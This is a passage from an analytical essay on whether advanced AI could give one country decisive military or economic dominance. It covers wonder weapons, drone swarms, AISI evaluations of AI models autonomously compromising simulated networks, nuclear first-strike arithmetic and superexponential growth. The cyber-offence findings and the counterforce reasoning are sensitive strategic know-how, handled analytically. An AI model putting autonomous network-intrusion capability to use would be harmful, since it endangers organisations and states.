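A more cautious version of the idea comes from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd and told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

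- suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon"
- shift the balance of power more slowly, as countries adopt it widely
- help people without expertise to make dangerous weapons
- act as an independent force outside human control
- make the world less stable while countries race to build it.

Nazi Germany used the term "wonder weapon" for arms that were supposed to turn the Second World War in its favour. Its Me 262 jet was faster than any Allied fighter, but Germany built too few of them too late to change the outcome.

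A wonder weapon would not necessarily give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Mitre expected it to upset the military balance in important regions, which is a much weaker claim. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a country could subdue its rivals in conventional conflicts while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could overcome their nuclear forces too.

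RAND suggests that better AI could produce military power through a disabling cyber strike, superior planning, autonomous weapons or "fog-of-war machines". These differ widely in what they require besides AI and in whom they would help.

**Superior planning** would need few new weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps in which a move looks good at first but turns out badly several decisions later. For example, a supply route might appear safe for five moves and fail on the sixth. A commander whose AI can look only five moves ahead would take it, and an enemy who can look seven ahead could set the trap. A small improvement in foresight could therefore give one side a sudden, large advantage.

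War is harder to calculate than chess, though, because commanders don't know where all the forces are. Errors accumulate with each step of a long plan, and an opponent that knows its planning is worse can keep more troops in reserve and refuse tempting offers. Better planning is also limited by the forces available, such as the number of missiles a country has.

**Autonomous weapons** would matter most in large numbers, so factories would become important again. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND calculation in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. Lanchester's square law, the best-known model of this kind, calculates a force's strength as the quality of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. A force outnumbered three to one would therefore need drones nine times as good to be evenly matched.

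The square law assumes that every drone can find and attack any enemy drone, which will not always be true of real swarms. Even so, it suggests that the country with the best AI could lose to one with adequate AI and more factories. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that strategic advantage increasingly goes to whoever can destroy expensive equipment cheaply, which does not require the most advanced AI. For example, a drone costing thousands of dollars only has to be good enough to hit a target costing millions.

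**Fog-of-war machines** would produce so many false signals and convincing deceptions that an enemy could not trust what it saw. An attacker could use one to conceal an invasion, but a defender could use one to hide its missiles and headquarters among decoys. Uncertainty hurts an attacker who wants to destroy everything at once more than a defender who only has to keep something intact, so these machines could make a decisive advantage harder to get.

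*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and RAND colleagues (2026), gives advice that fits this mixed picture. It recommends that the US military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, resilience against cyberattack, and "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A force built this way would be hard for anyone to disable with a single attack.

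### The evidence from cyberattacks

RAND describes a "splendid first cyber strike" that would disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

Cyberattack is also the capability that outsiders have measured best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

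AISI also used a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI found that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

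Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the newer Mythos version's better score could be luck. The broader trend is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, and models from two companies could do it soon afterwards.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. If Astra can do this, its abilities go well beyond those that AISI's tests established for Mythos Preview. But the designation is OpenAI's own judgment and doesn't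 include a success rate against a government's network.

### From a test range to a state's networks

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains. AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and is building harder tests with active defences. AI agents have attacked real organisations, including in the July 2026 intrusion, but a company is a much easier target than a nuclear power's military command.

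Monitoring can prevent an attacker from getting in through repeated attempts. An attacker who succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of getting into an unmonitored network at least once in five independent attempts. If the network is monitored, the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then close the weakness or disconnect the system.

A disabling strike also has to work almost everywhere at the same time. Suppose an attacker must shut down 100 separate military systems and has a 95 percent chance with each. On average five will survive, and the chance that none will is about 0.6 percent. That calculation assumes the systems fail independently. If they all run the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw could disable most of them, which is a good reason for armed forces not to rely on a single supplier.

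Some military systems are not connected to the internet, and an attacker may not know they exist. Finding them takes spying and preparation, sometimes over years, and the defender can undo this work overnight by replacing a computer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a defender with warning can quickly defeat cyber capabilities, so some analysts expect countries to use them mainly at the start of a conflict. The paper says it is far from clear that AI will give attackers a large tactical advantage.

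That assessment is from 2025, before the models described here, so it now deserves less weight on raw skill. Its point about warning still holds. Better AI might find a new way into a system within hours of losing an old one, but defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they have access to their own systems.

### Adoption or invention

The Cipher Brief argues that AI improves continuously, with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and suggests that the military lead may go to the country that can put AI into service fastest. It estimates that the best American models are only two to three months ahead of China's, and that China is probably ahead in spreading AI through its economy.

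Military history partly supports this view. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany used tanks far more effectively than Britain or France did in 1940. Although Mitre warned about wonder weapons, he told the Senate that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough.

How quickly organisations would adopt AGI is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives arguments for both fast and slow adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might solve its own adoption problems by learning how each organisation works. But signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding an organisation around one, and the large economic effects had not yet appeared at the time of writing. Armed forces would probably be slow to adopt AGI in peacetime,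 given how long they take just to approve a model.

The claim that there is no threshold is less convincing. Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI that improves gradually as developers add resources, AI that improves abruptly, and an intermediate "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in the rest. Even gradual improvement can have abrupt results, because a model either finds the flaw in an enemy's system or doesn't. A country could therefore cross an important threshold in hacking while its AI was still useless for designing submarines.

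The adoption argument is also much stronger for tanks and drones than for software. A cyberweapon doesn't need a factory, and its owner can copy it in seconds. An intelligence agency with a few hundred specialists could use it without retraining the army or waiting for the normal certification process. The agency would still need enough chips to run the AI model. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would take to redirect its country's computing power in an emergency, because a large supply in private hands may not help much in a crisis.

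Slow adoption can even favour the attacker, because a government can be too slow to protect itself from somebody else's AI as well as too slow to exploit its own. A small team can start using a new hacking model at once, but the defender has to repair thousands of systems, many of them old and some impossible to switch off. Pruet and colleagues make a similar point about encryption. Even if mathematicians had quickly found codes that could resist quantum computers, organisations would have needed many years to switch to them.

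Software is the most plausible route to a sudden military advantage for an actor whose AI lead is only a few months, because it needs no shipyards and avoids most of the bureaucracy. But its effects may be brief. A country that loses its military networks for a week still has its soldiers, ships and aircraft, and a nuclear power probably still has some working missiles. The attacker would need forces ready to move during that week to gain anything lasting, and these would mostly be the forces it had before the AI arrived.

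## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country that can still destroy its attacker's cities can refuse the attacker's demands, even if its army has lost and its networks are down. Between nuclear powers, a military lead from AI may therefore be very valuable, but it is not a decisive strategic advantage unless it removes the rival's ability to retaliate.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably hold. They made their case in an interview released in March 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By contrast, Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike practical by the mid-2030s.

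Winter-Levy explains that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons or money than on who is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues the Russian government cares enough about. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, yet they can't make North Korea do much either.

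Deterrence has limits too, because it protects only what a country might plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that a country with AGI could win proxy wars almost at will while its rivals' arsenals remained intact. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

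An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the weapons before they launch (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), disabling the command and communications systems that would order the launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight. A real attack would probably combine all three.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

The odds for 100 military systems in the previous section also apply to 100 nuclear launchers. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independent of the others, five survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is only 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is still just 37 percent. An attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of destroying them all needs about a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher.

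| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 50 | All of 100 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The defender can undo much of an attacker's progress by building more launchers. Even one surviving submarine can be enough to deter the attack, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

A weakness that all the launchers share would change these odds. Suppose all 100 need the same radio link, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling it. The attacker still has a 95 percent chance of stopping each launcher, and on average five work afterwards. But the chance of stopping all of them rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of cases, the attacker faces the entire arsenal.

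Real arsenals lie between these extremes. Several nuclear powers spread their weapons among silos, trucks, submarines and bombers, partly so that no single flaw affects them all. An attacker's systems can also share weaknesses. A decoy that fools an image-recognition program once will probably fool it everywhere.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

**Silos** don't move, so the attacker already knows where they are. Destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and AI could help engineers design more accurate missiles. Pimpale cites political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War. He argues that if future missiles land within a few metres of their targets, an attacker could use much smaller warheads with little fallout, and the death toll might fall from millions to tens of thousands.

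Even an accurate strike on missile silos fails if the missiles have already been launched. Many nuclear powers have prepared to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. The attacker's missiles therefore have to arrive before the defender can launch, or the attacker has to confuse the warning system first.

**Mobile launchers** are trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not. Crews hide the trucks under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. An AI trained on photographs of launchers, such as those China parades through Beijing, could search this data much faster than they can and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb.

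Speed matters because the area where a launcher might be grows with the square of the delay. A truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes reduces the area to a quarter. The real area is smaller because trucks need roads. The same relationship also helps the defender, since a truck that drives twice as fast has four times as much area to hide in.

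Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that an attacker who finds a launcher also has to send its location to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at once, across a large country that was trying to hide them.

Many countermeasures are cheap. A defender can cover stretches of road with netting, build dummy launchers that look and behave like real ones, or blind satellites in a crisis. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

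**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. Searchers must cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. They mostly rely on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other without either crew noticing in time.

AI could combine many faint clues to a submerged submarine's position, such as sonar readings, the slight magnetic disturbance from its steel hull, and the wake it may leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines large satellite constellations that use radar to detect wakes and lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, though the lasers would need clear weather. He accepts that satellites would find submarines only temporarily. Tracking them continuously would require underwater drones, which he expects AI to make much more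 capable.

Winter-Levy doubts that there could be enough of these drones. Most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position, and making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number. Horowitz adds that a sensor network on this scale would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. AI might help invent the batteries and electronics, but somebody would still have to build the sensors and deploy them, some close to a hostile coast.

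Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better sensors and underwater drones can protect missile submarines as well as threaten them. According to Clark and Walton, who study naval warfare, Russia has already fortified parts of the Arctic Ocean with networks of sensors, backed by aircraft and ships that can attack intruders, and China has done the same in the South and East China Seas. Defenders can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

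Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet ones did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking them, because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the Navy could track almost all of them. He adds that a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the United States might have been able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage never came close to making a splendid first strike possible, and in any event American leaders did not attempt one.

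The number of weapons an attacker has to find also depends on when it attacks. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most missile submarines are in port. Pimpale argues that in a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. The defender can quickly make more of its weapons hard to find by sending launchers and submarines out on patrol, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong.

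### Disabling command and communications

An attacker who cannot find the weapons might still stop anyone from using them. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a nuclear command system manages the forces, keeps war plans up to date, monitors threats, supports the leaders' decision and directs the forces to carry it out. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to interrupt the leaders' decision or the order to the forces on every available channel.

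AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or target early-warning satellites. It would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the bunker would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where it was.

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not on a network and that missiles can run on 1950s technology, but they accept that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. A nuclear command network is a much harder target than the simulated company networks that AI models have taken over. The American network includes more than 150 systems, some of them old, that use different software and radio frequencies, so one flaw is unlikely to disable them all.

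An attacker would probably also need to get into these systems well in advance and stay there undetected. Discovery could be disastrous, because the defender might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

Even completely cutting a country's nuclear communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it ever fully entered service. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass authority to launch to local commanders. Against a system like that, cutting communications could set off the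 retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

A cyberattack may be more useful for delaying the order to launch. A delay of even half an hour could let the attacker's missiles reach many of the silos before they launched their own, but it would not stop a submarine at sea from firing the next day.

### Intercepting the missiles

An attacker with good enough missile defences could tolerate some surviving launchers. Suppose the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and the defences stop 80 percent of whatever is fired. Each launcher then has a 1 percent chance of getting a warhead through. The defences raise the chance that no warhead gets through from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence to be what makes a disarming strike viable.

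Existing missile defences are far too weak to defeat nuclear deterrence. A missile from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels at 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping a given warhead, but it would run out of interceptors after 11. Its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent, assuming the shots are independent and there are no decoys.

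Better software could predict a missile's path more accurately, speed up the decision to fire and help distinguish real warheads from decoys. But an AI has to learn to recognise decoys from examples, which rivals have good reason to hide. Winter-Levy suggests that rivals could even teach the AI the wrong patterns by behaving misleadingly in missile tests they expect others to watch.

Interceptors in space can attack a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) examines the "absentee ratio", the ratio of interceptors in orbit to those in position to hit a given missile. If only one in 20 is in position, stopping 100 missiles launched together takes at least 2,000 interceptors, even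 if none misses.

The absentee ratio also makes defence more expensive. Pimpale uses a "cost-exchange ratio", which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, each interceptor would cost a tenth as much as the missile. But if 19 out of every 20 interceptors are somewhere else, the defender has to buy 20 to have one in position, which costs $2 million, twice the price of the missile.

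A country facing good missile defences could build more missiles and decoys, attack the interceptors, or use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Winter-Levy mentions smuggling a small bomb into the enemy's country.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

Militaries can test individual missiles, sensors and interceptors, but they can't test an attack on a rival's whole arsenal at once. The rival might mistake a realistic trial against its own networks or submarines for the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, which can include only the defences it knows about.

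An attacker's uncertainty about its rival's forces limits how confident it can be in a first strike, and better technology can't easily raise that limit. Suppose an AI calculates a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, which gives about a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If there is also a one in ten chance that the rival has hidden launchers or a countermeasure nobody has noticed, the overall chance of success falls to about 81 percent. Perfect weapons would raise it only to 90 percent.

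AI could also make it easier to hide things. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve military deception and so help deterrence survive. The "fog-of-war machines" described in the previous section would do this. An attacker with excellent AI might see through most deceptions, but it could not know whether it had seen through all of them.

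### Why deterrence might hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani base their case mainly on the attacker having a harder task than the defender. The attacker has to find the submarines and trucks, hit the silos and deal with any surviving weapons, all at nearly the same moment and without practice. The defender only has to keep a few weapons working, or make the attacker doubt that it has found them all. The defender also has time to respond while the attacker builds whatever the strike requires.

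Lalwani also asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To order a strike, the president would have to believe the claim and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. American leaders held back even during their nuclear monopoly, when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

People disagree about how much certainty the president would need. Many academics think that a strike destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders accept that view, AI could matter well before it made a perfect strike possible, because it could make threats to escalate more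 believable. But a country that expected to lose two cities would still have strong reasons not to start a war, and a rival that knew this could refuse many of its demands.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would survive a very fast takeoff. They think this depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, there is a "window of vulnerability" in which an arsenal that was safe a year earlier no longer is. They still expect testing, bureaucracy and the laws of physics to slow an attacker, but they want governments to take the possibility seriously.

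Software could open such a window without anyone noticing. Rivals would see a new sensor network in the ocean or thousands of interceptors in orbit and could start responding, but they would not see a better program for analysing satellite images that the attacker already collects. This seriously weakens the argument that defenders will adapt, at least for mobile launchers, where the data needed to find them may already exist. It matters much less for submarines, because software can't analyse signals that no sensor picks up.

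### A disarming strike in the 2030s

Pimpale published his essay on 25 June 2026. He accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but he thinks the main reason is cost. An attacker would have to:

- prevent launch on warning
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the silos
- stop any missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

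He argues that each of these is physically possible, but that doing all of them at the necessary scale has always been too expensive. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. The leader could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to respond.

Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets this scenario between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace and that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. The AI can do most programming and routine office work and helps human engineers design hardware, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. Pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working first-strike capability, including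 about 100,000 interceptors in space.

The tenfold saving is the most important and least supported assumption. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on producing what they sell, including materials, parts and physical work. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

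Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of office work, much of it hidden in the price of parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the price. A tenfold fall in cost is therefore possible for some products. But a company that builds 100,000 interceptors already divides its research costs among so many units that most of the remaining cost would be materials and factory work. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots, but it would need them most for products like these interceptors.

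The scenario also depends on the American lead over China growing. Pimpale puts the current lead at seven months. If it stayed that small, China would have the same cost-cutting AI before the United States was a third of the way through a two-year building programme. Pimpale expects the lead to grow because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and better AI will speed up AI research.

He thinks a rival that noticed in time could expand its arsenal, try to slow the leader's AI programme, or negotiate a treaty. Expansion would work at first but would eventually cost the rival more than it cost the leader. A treaty would be hard to get because the leader would be giving up an advantage for little in return. The essay gives a believable account of how deterrence could fail over several years, but it does not show that a lead of a few months would be enough.

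### What doubt alone can do

A disarming strike is dangerous even if it would fail. Leaders might attempt one in the mistaken belief that it would succeed, which would result in a nuclear war. Their rivals might also prepare for a strike that nobody is planning, because they can't tell how good the other side's AI is or how much its leaders trust it.

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their expectations come to match what it can do. He considers overconfidence the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability, because leaders who overestimate their surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. An AI that had found every launcher in an exercise could make leaders overconfident, even if a real opponent would hide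 its launchers much better.

Horowitz thinks the most important factor for the defender is how confident its government is that it could retaliate. A confident government can wait, check its information and keep people in charge of each decision. One that doubts its forces would survive has reasons to build more weapons or to use them sooner.

Having more weapons makes it harder for an attacker to destroy them all. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying every one falls from 37 percent with 100 launchers to 2 percent with 400. But a rival can't be sure that the new launchers are only for retaliation, so it may add weapons and interceptors of its own. Winter-Levy warns that even if deterrence survived, the result would be an arms race with all the expense and hostility of the Cold War.

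Launching on warning protects silos without requiring any new construction, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch is 0.1 percent a year under a cautious policy and 1 percent a year under launch on warning. Over ten years, the risk would be about 1 percent under the cautious policy and nearly 10 percent under launch on warning.

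A frightened government could go further. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give more people the authority to launch, so that assassinating the president would not prevent retaliation. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. A weaker country could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would all make a country harder to disarm, but they would also increase the risk of a nuclear war started by accident or by one rogue officer. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if AGI does threaten deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever builds it first.

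Horowitz also gives reasons to expect more restraint. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reason to distrust an AI trained on simulated nuclear attacks. AI could also detect a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. But this would help only if governments were confident enough in their arsenals to use the extra time.

Arms control currently offers little support for that confidence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. All three countries are modernising their arsenals, and no treaty now stops the United States and Russia from responding to doubts about AI with more warheads.

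Horowitz expects the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be the most tempted to automate their nuclear forces. A large and visible American lead in AI could give Russia and China similar doubts long before an American strike could actually prevent them from retaliating.

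## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew until every other economy was tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson, who researches AI's effects on growth, explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. The route would suit a cautious government because building, trading and investing break no international norms.

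Wealth alone would not enable a country to subdue a nuclear power, as America's limited leverage over Russia shows. But a country with 99 percent of the world's output could pay for the sensors, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike needs, and its rivals could not afford to respond. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might be 30 years ahead in technology. That estimate seems too high, since many countries have economies twice the size of a neighbour's without being 30 years ahead.

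### Why growth might speed up

A country today can use its output to build more machines but not to create more workers. AGI would remove that limit. The country could spend its output on chips and robots, then use what they produce to build more of them. If nothing else changed, output would double at regular intervals, because twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth would accelerate if some of the new workers did research that made every machine more productive. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before, which economists call superexponential growth.

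Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the growth of world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, although output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop ended when richer families started having fewer children. AGI might restore it, because more output could be used to build more robots, which could also produce new ideas.

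Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and finds that most are unlikely to settle the question. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

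### What a head start becomes

Under ordinary exponential growth, a head start never turns into dominance. Suppose two economies double every 30 years, and one is half a year behind the other. The leader is 2^(0.5/30) times as large, or about 1 percent larger, and a century later it is still about 1 percent larger.

Superexponential growth works differently. The simplest version is an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In suitable units, its output is

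Y = 1/(T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date on which the formula gives infinite output. Output doubles whenever the remaining time, T − t, halves. A follower on the same curve, L years behind, has an output of 1/(T − t + L). Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives

1 + L/(T − t)

The head start, L, stays the same, but T − t shrinks towards zero, so the ratio grows without limit. The table shows what happens if the follower is half a year behind.

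| Time left before T | Time the leader needs to double again | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 years | 3 months | 2 times |
| 20 days | 10 days | 10 times |
| 0.005 years (about 2 days) | 22 hours | 101 times |

Davidson uses a version of this curve in which countries differ in size at the start: Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k sets the pace. A smaller economy reaches its own T later. Suppose the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and a rival half its size grows at 1.5 percent. After 30 years, the leader is 11 times as large as the rival.

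No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so output has to fall below the curve before T. The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on when this happens. The 101-fold gap in the table appears only if the leader's economy can double in less than a day.

Suppose instead that both countries speed up until their output doubles once a year, and then continue at that pace. A leader half a year ahead stays 1.4 times as large as the follower. If the fastest possible doubling takes three months, the leader ends up four times as large, and if it takes one month, 64 times as large. The same formula turns a lead in AI into a multiple of capability. If growth eventually stops because technology has reached its limits, the follower reaches those limits half a year later and the gap disappears.

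### How fast robots could build robots

How fast an economy could double depends on factories, mines and power stations. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to take off later than AI research and to accelerate more slowly.

*The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold because each worker is twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and the robots and factories build a full copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage, by far the most speculative, is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products.

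A separate estimate, in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also finds that physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades, if robots did all the work. It uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others, which show how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy uses up to make more of them. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about this estimate, the figure holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

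A half-year lead would not be decisive even if economies doubled every year, which would be far faster than anything in economic history. The leader would end up only 1.4 times as large as the follower. To dominate, the leader would need a longer lead, a larger initial share of the world economy, or further acceleration.

RAND's growth simulations are much more modest. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers and make more copies of itself. Sytsma ran the comparison 1,000 times with different assumptions.

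| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size in 2045, relative to Tool World | 1 | 3.55 |

A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average size. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster because AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The result depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could support, and next on the share of output spent on computing.

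The simulations compare two possible futures for one economy, Agent World and Tool World, so they do not show one country outgrowing another. They leave out trade, the spread of technology between countries, and explicit limits on energy. Even if the leading country followed the Agent World path and its rival followed the Tool World path for 20 years, an economy 3.55 times as large would give the leader a great advantage, but far less than domination.

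### Construction time and raw materials

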